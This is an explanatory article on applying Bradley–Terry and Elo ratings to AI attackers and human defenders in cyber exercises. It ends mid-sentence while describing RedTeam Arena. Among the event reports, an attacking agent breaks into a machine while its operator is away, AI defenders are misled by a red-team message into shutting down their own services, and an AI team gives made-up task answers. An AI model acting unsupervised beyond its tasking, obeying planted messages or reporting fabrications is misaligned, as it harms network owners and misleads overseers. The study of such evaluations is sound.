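# Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings for AI attackers against human defenders in cyber exercises

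## What are Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings?

Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings are statistical methods for turning the results of head-to-head matches into one number per participant. This number, called a rating, estimates the participant's strength. The larger the gap between two ratings, the more likely the higher-rated side is to win. Chess federations use these methods to rank players, and public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots. The methods can also rate attackers and defenders in a live cyber exercise, where the attacker is an AI agent (a model with its tools and instructions) that tries to break into a computer network, and the defender is a human team, also called a blue team, that tries to stop it. A match is one attempt by one attacker against one defender on one network, under fixed rules and a time limit.

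Ratings work well for chess because any player can play any other. Cyber exercises are harder to rate because attackers only face defenders, matches are few, and many end without a clear winner. How much we can learn about an AI attacker from a rating under these conditions depends on how Bradley–Terry and Elo work. Both start from the same short formula.

### The trouble with win rates

The share of matches a player wins depends on the opponents as well as on the player's own strength. Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the chess rating system, pointed out in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) that a player's total score reflects performance only against the opponents that player happened to meet. He also wanted to compare players who had never met.

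Suppose attacker A wins 6 of 10 matches against a team of novices, and attacker B wins 5 of 10 against a team of experts. A has the higher win rate, 60% to 50%. A third attacker, C, plays both teams and wins 8 of 10 against the novices and 5 of 10 against the experts. C matched B against the experts and did better than A against the novices, so B is probably stronger than A despite the lower win rate. A rating system makes this kind of comparison across all the results at once and gives each competitor a numerical rating.

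Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* describes a proof that ranking by total wins and ranking by fitted ratings produce the same order if everyone plays everyone else equally often. Even then, the ratings also estimate how likely each side is to win.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each participant a strength, written u, which can be any number, positive or negative. The chance that participant i beats participant j is then

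P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal strengths give a chance of one half. An advantage of one unit gives 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. The chance never quite reaches 100%, so the weaker side always has some hope of an upset.

The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. It is zero for an even match, positive for a favourite and negative by the same amount for the underdog. Rearranging the formula gives

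ln(P / (1 − P)) = u_i − u_j

The log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two strengths. Many authors instead write the model with π = exp(u), so the chance that i beats j becomes π_i / (π_i + π_j). For example, a participant with π = 4 beats one with π = 1 four times in five. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces a passage in which Bradley and Terry recommended judging differences on the logarithms of π, because those lie on a linear scale.

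Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect about two dozen justifications for this curve in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. One of the simplest, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, is that odds should multiply along a chain. If X beats Y at 2 to 1, and Y beats Z at 3 to 1, then X should beat Z at 6 to 1. Applying that rule to every set of three participants gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the normal bell curve instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits.

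The chain rule lets us compare participants who never faced each other. In the example above, C has odds of 4 to 1 against the novices, and B is as strong as C. The model therefore gives B an 80% chance of beating the novices, even though B never faced them. A beat them 60% of the time, so B's lead over A in log-odds is ln 4 − ln 1.5, or 0.98.

The formula uses only differences in strength, so adding 5 to every strength leaves every win chance unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the analyst has to choose one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two common choices, which are to make all the strengths sum to zero or to set one reference participant's strength to zero. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) uses a version of the first, under which π can be read as the odds of beating the average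 player. Under any of these conventions, a rating has meaning only relative to other ratings on the same list. Two exercises with no participants in common produce lists with unrelated zero points, so the same number on both lists does not indicate the same strength.

### The Elo scale

Elo ratings express the same differences in larger units. To convert, multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, which is about 174, and add any convenient constant. One unit of log-odds is therefore about 174 Elo points, and the win chance becomes

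P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

where R is the Elo rating. Under this formula a gap of 400 points always means odds of 10 to 1.

| Gap in Elo points | Log-odds | Odds for the stronger side | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The official table of FIDE (2023), the World Chess Federation, matches at 100 and 200 points but has 92% at 400, a small difference that arises because Elo built the original chess table on the bell curve. The familiar four-digit numbers are traditional. Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American chess players already used it, and wrote that other numbers would have worked as well.

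A small rating gap means that each side has a nearly even chance of winning. In late November 2026, the top two models on Arena, the largest public chatbot leaderboard, had 1527 and 1520 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. That seven-point gap gives the leader a 51% chance of winning a comparison with the second-place model. Even the model in 29th place, at 1482, would have a 44% chance against the leader.

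### Fitting all the results at once

Analysts estimate the unknown strengths from match results. One way is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose an attacker won 6 of 10 matches against one defender. The probability of that exact sequence of wins and losses would be 0.00098 if the attacker's true chance of winning each match were 50%, 0.00119 if it were 60%, and 0.00095 if it were 70%. The probability is highest at 60%, so the estimated rating gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 units, which is about 70 Elo points in the attacker's favour.

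The principle is the same with many participants. For any proposed list of ratings, the formula gives the probability of each result. The analyst multiplies these probabilities together, and a computer searches for the list with the largest product. The method fails for an undefeated participant, since no finite rating is high enough. Under the resulting ratings, each participant's expected number of wins against its actual opponents equals the number it won. Two attackers with six wins each can receive different ratings, because the one that faced stronger defenders needs a higher rating for the formula to yield six expected wins.

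A simple search can start with π = 1 for everyone. For each participant i in turn, it adds up 1/(π_i + π_j) over all of i's matches, where j is the opponent, and divides i's number of wins by that sum to get the new π_i. It repeats this until the numbers settle. Newman found a rearrangement of this procedure that is more than a hundred times faster in some cases, though speed hardly matters for a handful of teams.

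### Updating after each match

The other way is to keep a running rating for everyone and adjust it after each match. The Elo update is

R′ = R + K × (result − expected)

Here R is the old rating and R′ is the new one. The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the win chance from the Elo formula. K sets how far a single match can move a rating. FIDE sets K to 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for players who have reached a rating of 2400.

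An attacker rated 1500 has an expected result of 0.36 against a defender rated 1600. With K = 32, a win raises the attacker's rating by 32 × (1 − 0.36), about 20 points, to 1520, and lowers the defender's by the same amount to 1580. A loss lowers the attacker's rating by only 32 × 0.36, about 12 points, to 1488, and raises the defender's to 1612. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected result does. When the ratings are accurate, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

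Fang and colleagues describe each Elo update as a small step towards the maximum likelihood answer, based on one match. The quantity in brackets, result minus expected, gives the direction that makes the match's result more probable, and K sets the length of the step. Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, unlike a fit to all the results at once.

"Elo" can refer to either the 400-point scale or this update rule. A leaderboard can therefore publish ratings on the Elo scale without using the update rule to compute them.

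### Origins

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out the model before it had either of its usual names, in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929; roughly, "the calculation of tournament results as a maximum-likelihood problem"). Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others, and tried the method on the New York masters' tournament of 1924. Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion who had won that tournament, wrote to Zermelo in appreciation. Few others noticed the paper, and according to Glickman, who dates it to 1928, the field was mostly inactive for about the next 25 years.

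Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and it is now named after them. Elo began work in 1959 on a committee of the United States Chess Federation, which adopted the new system in 1960. FIDE adopted it in 1970. The update rule met chess officials' need for a method they could apply by hand to thousands of players whose abilities were changing.

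In May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented a website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The first leaderboard used Elo updates to rate nine models from about 4,700 votes. By December the site had more than 130,000 votes, and LMSYS, the group running it, announced a switch to a Bradley–Terry fit (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). The group had the complete match history, and most of the models did not change, so it did not need to update ratings one game at a time. The site is now called Arena, and its released ranking code can fit a basic Bradley–Terry model to its public data.

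### What the ratings assume

A Bradley–Terry fit assumes that each participant's strength stayed the same while the results were collected. LMSYS's leaderboard violated this assumption by pooling votes for the versions of GPT-4 from before and after OpenAI's June 2023 update. When LMSYS separated the votes, the two versions' ratings were 1201 and 1152. An AI attacker can meet the assumption if its operators freeze its model, tools and instructions, but a human team that learns from its first few matches does not. Elo handles changes in strength better because newer results gradually outweigh older ones.

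The fit also assumes that matches are independent, meaning that once the strengths are known, the result of one match doesn't help predict the next. Multiplying the probabilities together is valid only under this assumption. Defenders who share notes between matches about an attacker's methods would violate it. Fang and colleagues also require that who plays whom not depend on the participants' strengths.

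Finally, the Bradley–Terry model gives each participant one number to cover every opponent. Ten chess players form 45 pairs, and each pair could have its own win chance. The model calculates all 45 chances from ten strengths, only nine of which can vary independently because the zero point is arbitrary. With so few numbers to estimate, a modest number of matches can be enough, but the model cannot represent cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. If one attacker does well against teams that watch network traffic and badly against teams that guard user accounts, while another attacker does the reverse, one rating per attacker cannot describe both patterns.

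## What results do live cyber exercises produce?

Live cyber exercises seldom produce the data a Bradley–Terry fit needs, which is a list of matches, each with a named attacker, a named defender and a winner. Most organisers publish a table of points for the defenders, while the attackers often work as one large team and get no rating. AI agents joined the attacking side at several events in 2026, usually with human experts directing them. The published accounts of these events contain no rating table of AI attackers against live human defenders, and such a table may not exist.

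A match graph, which has a point for each participant and a line between any two that met in a match, can help show what an exercise's results could support. In a cyber exercise, lines connect only attackers to defenders, unlike in a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone and every pair is connected. At many cyber exercises, all the lines lead to a single attacker.

### The US collegiate competitions

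The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) is a yearly American contest in which student teams defend computer networks. The organisers supply a red team of experienced hackers, which attacks all the teams during the same hours. Teams earn points for keeping services running and completing business tasks, and lose points when the red team breaks in. Regional winners go on to a national final.

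Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that the company entered its Claude model as a defender in two western regional rounds. In the eight-hour qualifier that February, Claude placed 10th of 28 teams. The red team attacked Claude less aggressively than the human teams it faced, which helped Claude's result, although its operators had accidentally given it an outdated tool for running commands. In the regional round in March, with better tools, Claude placed 6th of 9. It did not have to defend the physical equipment that the students did, such as security cameras, but it could not log on to one of its servers because the server displayed an animated aquarium at login, and the text of the animation filled the model's working memory.

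In the qualifier, a single red team attacked all 28 defending teams, so the match graph is a star. The defenders all faced the same opponent, so the results allow some comparison between them. The results can't show whether this red team was better than another, because no other attacker took part.

In Claude's five other contests that year, teams solved security puzzles without a live opponent. One, run by the training company Hack The Box, had 161 teams and 20 challenges, giving up to 3,220 yes-or-no results. Claude solved 19 challenges and placed 30th. Anthropic calculated that it would have placed 22nd if its operator had not started it 32 minutes late. Its other results ranged from 297th of 10,460 teams in a contest aimed at high-school students to no challenges solved in two of the hardest events. Puzzle contests give much cleaner data than CCDC, but puzzles do not react to the attacker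 as a human team would.

By March 2026 both sides of the western regional were using AI. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) describes the event from the red team's side. Three weeks earlier, Qweary had built Swarnam, a set of cooperating Claude agents for attacking networks, and some of the about 30 people on the red team used it during the two-day event. Anthropic gave each of the eight student teams $100 of Claude usage, and two Anthropic research fellows entered another defending team made up of 30 to 40 Claude agents. The event therefore matched AI-assisted attackers against AI-assisted defenders, except when the all-AI team was defending.

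Qweary filed more than 30 reports of successful attacks on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 per event before Swarnam. That count comes from one person, the tool's builder, and the network had nearly twice as many scored services to attack as those at earlier events in the season. The red team's eight student volunteers would make a better comparison, because four used Swarnam and four did not. Qweary calls the difference in output immense but gives no figures for the two groups. Their output would be hard to separate anyway, because Qweary used Swarnam to hand access to teammates and to finish attacks that others had begun.

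The all-AI team finished fifth of nine, but its placing is a poor measure of how well it resisted attack. It did worse than most student teams at keeping services running and lost more points to the red team than most of them did. But Qweary estimated that it answered more business tasks than all the other teams combined, although the organisers judged over half of its answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete. The scores also left out some attacks, because after the first day the head of scoring told the red team to report only break-ins that were new, creative or especially damaging.

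At the national final in April 2026, ten student teams and an Anthropic team of up to 32 agents defended against a red team. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how two red team members, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. The AI team finished seventh of eleven.

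This split matters for ratings because the match graph has two disconnected pieces if we treat the two groups of attackers as separate participants. One is a star with ten student teams, and the other is a single line between Cowen and Anderson's group and the AI team. The AI team may have been better than seventh place suggests if Cowen and Anderson attacked harder than their colleagues did, or worse if they went easier on it, and we can't tell which from the final standings.

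The attacking agents at the final did some of the work alone. While Cowen was out buying lunch, one of them noticed that a defending team had installed new software, found its default password in a database, broke into the machine and passed the password to the other agents. But Cowen and Anderson gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for mistakes. Another red-team member, Dan Borges, had an agent that installed malware on his laptop to see what the malware would do. A rating computed from these results would apply to experts working with agents, and could differ greatly from the rating of the same agents working alone.

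### Standoff

Standoff, a series of exercises run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, has many attacking teams instead of one. At Standoff 17 in the summer of 2026, 23 attacking teams from six countries faced nine defending teams for four days, according to SecurityLab's *Исторический блэкаут и проверка цифровой копии «Вкусно — и точка»*, a post on the company's blog. The attackers caused 245 "critical events", such as cutting a fictional country's power supply. The defenders detected 551 incidents, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (roughly, "AI has entered the cyber range").

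With 23 attackers and nine defenders, there are 207 possible pairings, far more than at any of the collegiate events. The published totals combine all the teams, so they don't show which pairs met or who won. Analysts could compare the attackers with one another if the organisers published which team caused each event and whose network it hit, along with the failed attempts. Ratings based on complete records would still mainly measure teams of people, with whatever AI help they used.

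AI agents had a more explicit role in the exercise that Positive Technologies held in October 2026. For eight hours, security teams from companies and public bodies investigated attacks by people and by AI agents, and had to tell them apart. The organisers scored the teams on how accurately they investigated and how much damage the fictional business would have suffered. The winning team, NullSec, preserved the most profit, and another team, beCloud, won a separate award for identifying the source of the attacks. The company's automated defender, MaxPatrol O2, also took part, but Antipov notes that the organisers published no comparable score for it.

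These scores measure how well the defenders reconstructed attacks, from the point of entry to the attacker's goal. A team could score well by reconstructing an attack that had succeeded, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the attacker lost. The published results also don't separate the AI attackers from the human ones.

Two tests give some evidence of how Standoff's agents perform without close supervision. In a September 2026 trial, 33 of 310 agents (about 11%) completed an entire training attack. In an earlier experiment, at an economic forum in St Petersburg, the organisers had four agents attack a network resembling a company's. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* (roughly, "Robot hackers against live defenders") that these agents completed whole attacks but sometimes got stuck or needed an operator to correct them. For that reason, in the version that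 Positive Technologies planned to offer human teams in late 2026, a specialist watches the agents and can step in when a mistake would end the exercise.

The specialist's help improves the training, but because it comes just when the agent is about to fail, it also turns some of the agent's losses into wins. A rating fitted to these results would be too high for the agent alone, unless the organisers recorded the interventions and counted each match that had one as a loss.

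### NATO's exercises

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia, runs two large exercises, one mainly for defenders and one for attackers. The defensive one, Locked Shields, is similar in design to CCDC. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day event in which a red team attacks many blue teams, each responsible for more than 140 machines. Blue teams earn points for resisting attacks, reporting incidents and keeping services available. The 2026 edition had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). If we count the red team as one attacker, the exercise yields only one pairing per blue team.

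Crossed Swords trains the attacking side. Teige's *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (2026) reports that the 2026 exercise ran from 2 to 6 November in Tallinn, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. Participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations using Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted users access to its cybersecurity models. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) mentions an emphasis on human oversight but doesn't report whom the agents faced or how often they succeeded, so we can't draw a match graph for Crossed Swords. The organisers may still have useful records, since an exercise for attackers has more reason than one for defenders to track what each attacker did.

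### An experiment with AI on both sides

The clearest evidence of how much a defender matters comes from an experiment with AI rather than human defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested an AI attacker on practice networks, first without defenders and then with them. The attacker's success rate was between 41% and 100% without defenders, and between 0% and 55% with them.

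Those two ranges cover different sets of networks. The 41% is the share of flags (hidden markers that prove access) that the attacker captured across eight networks on a platform called MHBench. The undefended tests also included two commercial training labs where the researchers had no way to install a defender. The direct comparisons are fewer, and most show a larger effect:

- On two MHBench networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when nobody defended and none against the most effective defence.
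- On a military intelligence scenario it went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none.
- On a company network the number of machines it took over fell by 45%.

The choice of defender also mattered. On the company network, the 45% drop came with Claude Opus 4.6 defending. When a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended instead, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. That result is well outside the 0–55% range. On MHBench, though, the smaller model was as good as the larger one at denying flags.

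The match graph is again a star, this time with an AI attacker at the centre and several versions of an AI defender around it. The researchers varied the defending model and where they placed it, from a single agent at a bottleneck in the network to one agent on every machine. The results are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for comparing attackers. We also can't learn from them how the attacker would do against a human team. That would take matches between the same attacker and people, on the same networks and under the same time limit.

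### What this means for ratings

The table sets out the pairings at each event, counting a red team as one attacker unless its members had separate targets.

| Event | Attackers | Defenders | Pairings | Match graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC western qualifier, 2025 | One human red team | 27 human teams, Claude | 28 | Star |
| CCDC western regional, 2025 | One human red team | 8 human teams, Claude | 9 | Star |
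| CCDC western regional, 2026 | One red team, partly using AI | 8 student teams, one AI team | 9 | Star |
| CCDC national final, 2026 | Red team in two groups, both using AI | 10 student teams, one AI team | 11 | Two separate pieces |
| Standoff 17, 2026 | 23 teams | 9 teams | Up to 207 | Unpublished |
| Standoff, October 2026 | People and AI agents | Company and public-sector teams | Unpublished | Unpublished |
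| Crossed Swords, 2026 | Participants using AI agents | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges, 2026 | One AI attacker | Versions of an AI defender | One per version | Star |

Live exercises produce few results for the effort involved. The 2026 western regional took two days and about 30 attackers, and produced nine pairings. Treating each attempt on each machine as a separate match would give more results, but those matches would not be independent. One stolen password may open several machines, as it could have done for Cowen's agents, and one success would then count as several wins. Ratings fitted to these matches would look more precise than they were.

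Scoring by points is a further obstacle, because someone has to decide what counts as a win. If stealing any data is a win for the attacker, a strong red team might beat every defender, and the results would barely distinguish the teams. A stricter rule, such as requiring the attacker to take control of a particular server within four hours, would probably split the wins more evenly. The organisers would need to choose the rule before the event, because an analyst who chooses it afterwards can change which team ranks higher.

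Another approach is to treat each team in the final standings as having beaten every team below it. The 28 teams in the 2025 qualifier would then supply 378 results, but these all come from a single ranking, so they carry much less information than 378 separate matches would. They also compare only defenders, so they would produce no rating for the attacker.

Combining several events would give more data, but the network changes each time. Claude placed 6th of 9 in the western regional in 2025, and Anthropic's agents placed 5th of 9 in 2026. The higher placing may not reflect an improvement, because between the two events the organisers built a larger network, the red team acquired AI agents and the student teams got AI help. Anthropic's setup had probably changed too. To link two events, at least one participant has to take part in both without changing much in between. A frozen AI agent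 would suit this role, but none of the organisers is known to have used one.

AI agents are also easy to run many times. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues limited each MHBench run to 60 minutes, and researchers can reset such a network and start again. Repeating a match is useful because an agent may behave differently each time. At the 2026 western regional, the red team sent the AI defenders a message suggesting that they look more closely at their own files. The defenders then began shutting down their own services and took a long time to recover. Researchers can't tell from one run whether this was a rare event or a weakness that would appear in half of all matches.

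Human teams can't start afresh in the same way, because they learn from each match. To get 20 independent results for one AI attacker against human defenders, an organiser therefore needs about 20 teams that haven't faced it before, or enough new networks and attack methods that experience from earlier matches helps little.

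## How are attackers and defenders rated when they never switch sides?

The Bradley–Terry model needs only a small change to rate attackers and defenders as two separate pools. The resulting ratings can rank the members of each pool by strength, but they can't show whether the attackers are better at attacking than the defenders are at defending.

### The two-pool model

The two-pool model gives each attacker i a strength a_i and each defender j a strength d_j. The log-odds that the attacker wins equal the difference between them:

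ln(P / (1 − P)) = a_i − d_j

An analyst can fit these strengths in the usual way. The analyst can then use them to predict the results of pairings that never took place, as long as the matches played connect all the participants.

Attackers never play each other, so everything we learn about their relative strength comes through defenders. Suppose attacker A beats a certain defender 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and attacker B beats the same defender half the time. Subtracting one log-odds from the other gives

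(a_A − d) − (a_B − d) = a_A − a_B = ln 3

The defender's strength cancels out, and A is 1.10 units, or 191 Elo points, stronger than B. This gap means that A's odds of winning are three times B's against any defender. If B beats a tougher team 25% of the time, A should beat it 50% of the time. If B beats a weak team 90% of the time, A should beat it 96% of the time. The gap doesn't predict the result of a match between A and B, because no such match exists.

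Hamilton and colleagues give another derivation of the same result, which dates from 1978. Suppose A and B each face the defender once. The chance that A wins and B loses is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, and the chance of the reverse is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. When only one of them wins, it is therefore A three times out of four, just as if A had played B directly at odds of 3 to 1. The two chances are the same against the tougher team.

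If two attackers both beat the same defender, or both lose, the results don't show which attacker is stronger. An organiser who wants to compare attackers should therefore look for defenders who will beat some of them and lose to others.

### Why the ratings can't show who is more skilled

The rules of an exercise may favour one side. A long time limit helps the attackers, for example, and a well-maintained network helps the defenders. We can try to represent this with a constant m, which is positive if the conditions favour attackers:

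ln(P / (1 − P)) = m + a_i − d_j

But the right-hand side equals (a_i + m) − d_j, so if we add m to every attacker's strength and delete the constant, every win chance stays the same. The table shows three sets of Elo ratings that fit the same results equally well.

| Advantage the rules give attackers | Attacker A | Attacker B | Defender X | Defender Y | A's chance against X | B's chance against Y |
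|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1600 | 1700 | 1500 | 1400 | 64% | 85% |
| 200 points | 1400 | 1500 | 1500 | 1400 | 64% | 85% |
| −200 points | 1800 | 1900 | 1500 | 1400 | 64% | 85% |

In the second row, the attackers and defenders are equally strong on average and the attackers win because the rules help them. In the third, the attackers are so much stronger that they win despite the rules. More matches would not help us choose between the rows, because all three predict the same results.

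Ratings of 1600 for the attacker and 1500 for the defender therefore mean that the attacker has a 64% chance of winning under the rules of that exercise, not that the attacker is more skilled. If the organisers halved the time limit, the same attacker might be rated 1400 and the same defender 1500.

Chess analysts can separate the advantage of playing White from the difference in players' strength because players alternate colours. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) describes a standard model in which players i and j have strengths u_i and u_j, and h is the advantage of playing White. The log-odds that i beats j are u_i − u_j + h when i has White and u_i − u_j − h when i has Black. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2h, and averaging them leaves u_i − u_j.

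Using 24,888 games from 14 years of the US Chess Open, Glickman estimated that White wins 54.5% of decisive games between two equal players of average strength, an advantage of about 32 Elo points. This advantage can be separated from skill because chess players switch colors. In a cyber exercise, the attacker never defends, so any advantage from attacking can't be separated from the attacker's skill.

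Some software will report a value for m anyway. An analyst can get one by requiring the attackers' strengths and the defenders' strengths each to average zero. The constant m is then the log-odds that an average attacker beats an average defender. This is a useful summary of the exercise, but it still combines the effect of the rules with any difference in skill between the pools.

Ratings can predict results accurately without being meaningful. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (Fujii, 2023) trained neural networks to rate images of handwritten digits from comparisons that favoured the image on the left. One part of each network produced the ratings and another corrected for this bias. One version predicted 93.7% of results correctly but gave the highest ratings to the lowest digits, because the correcting part had learned to reverse the order. A version designed to prevent this predicted 94.6%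 correctly, so the problem was hard to detect from accuracy alone.

A frozen AI attacker that links two exercises can also give the zero point more meaning, because defenders' ratings can be measured against that attacker. Suppose organisers repeat an exercise with the same network and rules, and set that attacker's rating to 1500 both times. If the defenders' average rating rises from 1450 to 1550, the defenders have become better at stopping that attacker.

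The analyst can also use an undefended network as the reference, treating it as a defender with a strength of zero. Each team's strength then measures how much it reduces an attacker's log-odds compared with no defender. This would not work on the networks where attackers captured every flag in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' undefended tests, because a perfect record gives no finite estimate.

### When participants play both roles

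Organisers could have the same participants attack in some matches and defend in others. The simplest model then gives each participant one strength for both roles, as in chess. Suppose team X wins 80% of its attacks on team Y, and Y wins 60% of its attacks on X. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the advantage of attacking, and half their difference, 0.49, is X's lead over Y. In Elo points, the advantage of attacking is 156 and X's lead is 85.

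This only works if a team that is good at attacking is equally good at defending. That is doubtful for people, who often specialise. It is also doubtful for an AI agent, which would need different tools and instructions to defend a network and might be better treated as a different participant when defending.

The alternative is to give each participant two ratings, one for attacking and one for defending. With only two teams, X's attackers face only Y's defenders and Y's attackers face only X's, so the match graph splits into two pieces. Three teams that each attack the other two are enough to connect all six ratings.

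Even then, the attack ratings can still absorb any constant advantage. But the same participants now make up both pools, so it is reasonable to set their average attack rating equal to their average defence rating. The constant m then measures how much attacking helps when members of this group play each other. Its value might differ for another group, especially if most of its members had trained as attackers.

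Several recent tests of language models in games compare the same model in different roles. *SocialGym* (2026) covers six games in which a minority of players hide their role from the rest, and it gives each model separate Elo ratings for playing in the minority and in the majority. Across 60 combinations of model and game, the median gap between the two ratings was 190 points, and the gap exceeded 100 points in 37 of them.

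Part of such a gap comes from the game itself. *SocialGym* estimates that part by having every player move at random and measuring how often each side wins. In the game Resistance, random play was balanced, so the paper attributes the spies' advantage to the models' play. This baseline would be little use in a cyber exercise, because an attacker typing random commands would almost never break in. *SocialGym* also includes games in which one model controls every player. A cyber exercise could similarly have one AI model both attack and defend, although the result would apply only to that model.

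Ratings can also vary much more in one role than in the other. In the game Undercover, models' ratings ranged from 815 to 1521 as civilians, but only from 781 to 995 as the undercover player. The two-pool model can estimate these spreads even when nobody switches sides, because each spread depends only on rating differences within one pool. If the defenders' ratings in an exercise spanned 700 points and the attackers' spanned 200, the choice of defending team would affect the result more than the choice of AI attacker.

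A single overall rating can hide large differences between roles. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 models took turns setting programming puzzles for each other and solving them. GPT-5.5, run with low reasoning effort, ranked 5th at solving and 12th at setting, while GPT-5.4-mini ranked 10th at solving and 5th at setting. Each model played both roles equally often in every duel, so at least no model's overall Elo rating benefited from playing the easier role more often.

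*Game Arena* (2026), which tested models on the hidden-role game Werewolf, points out that when roles are uneven, ordinary ratings mix a model's skill with the usual win rates of the roles it happened to get. The paper instead splits each model's score into contributions from each role. An exercise that lets teams switch sides should do the same, or at least have every team play as many matches attacking as defending.

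### Defenders as test questions

The two-pool model is mathematically identical to the Rasch model, which psychologists and educators use to analyse tests. In that model, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Attackers correspond to the people taking the test, and defenders to the questions. The comparison is imperfect because defenders, unlike test questions, can learn from earlier attacks, but it lets us use results that statisticians have proved about the Rasch model.

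Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* that maximum likelihood estimates can converge to the wrong values if one pool stays small while the other grows. This could easily happen in a cyber exercise. Suppose an organiser recruits hundreds of human teams to each face two AI attackers, A and B, once, and A is truly ln 3, or 191 Elo points, stronger than B.

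Results from teams that beat both attackers, or lose to both, don't help estimate the gap. Among the teams that lose to exactly one, three-quarters lose to A. The fit gives each of these teams the rating at which its expected number of losses in two matches is one, which is halfway between A and B. For A to beat a team at that midpoint 75% of the time, A has to be ln 3 above it, and B has to be ln 3 below it. The estimated gap is therefore 2 ln 3, or 382 points, which is twice the true value.

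Recruiting more teams doesn't correct the error, because each new team adds another unknown strength and only two results to estimate it from. The error shrinks if each team faces more attackers. The analyst can instead use conditional maximum likelihood, which here uses only the teams that lost to one attacker and beat the other. A beat three of these teams for every one that B beat, so the estimated gap is ln 3, which is correct.

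Peng and colleagues prove that ordinary maximum likelihood estimates approach the true ratings as both pools grow together, even if each participant meets only a small fraction of the other pool. Their simulations used pools of 500 or more, so these results give little reason to trust ratings from an exercise with nine defending teams.

AI researchers already use a two-pool model for tests. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 21 language models as judges of conversations. Each test item was a pair of conversations, one of which contained a deliberate flaw. The judge won if it picked the better conversation, located the flaw and identified its type; otherwise, the item won. Fitting all the results together put the judges and the items on one Elo scale, on which the judges ranged from 762 to 1959.

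The judges' ranking barely changed when the researchers kept only 10% of the results. Its rank correlation with the full ranking stayed above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a two-pool fit can work when most pairings are missing. But each judge still had roughly 65 results, and the judges' ratings spanned nearly 1200 points, which made them easy to tell apart. Attackers with only five matches each are much harder to rate.

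Tang and colleagues also checked a sample of items by hand and found that those with wrong or ambiguous labels mostly had the highest difficulty ratings, so they removed the hardest 5% from the published test. Exercise organisers should likewise check any defender with a surprisingly high rating. The team may be excellent, but the attacks may also have failed because a server was down or the attacker's tools were broken.

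The ratings also depended on which model wrote the test items. GPT-5.5 wrote the original items and ranked 2nd as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items instead, GPT-5.5 fell to 7th and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Something similar could happen when an AI attacker faces teams that use the same model to help them defend, as Claude did at the 2026 western regional. The attacker's rating might be quite different against teams that use another model.

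### Adding a term for the network

Some networks are harder to break into than others, whoever is defending them. If an exercise uses several networks, a defender's rating will partly reflect which networks they were given. One solution is to rate the networks as well.

LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, launched in September 2024, used this approach in a game where people tried to get a chatbot to say a target phrase. The humans were the attackers and the AI models were the defenders, the opposite of the arrangement in this kind of cyber exercise. LMSYS treated each round as a match between a player and a combination of a model and a phrase. If the player's strength is p, the model's resistance is v and the phrase's difficulty is w, then

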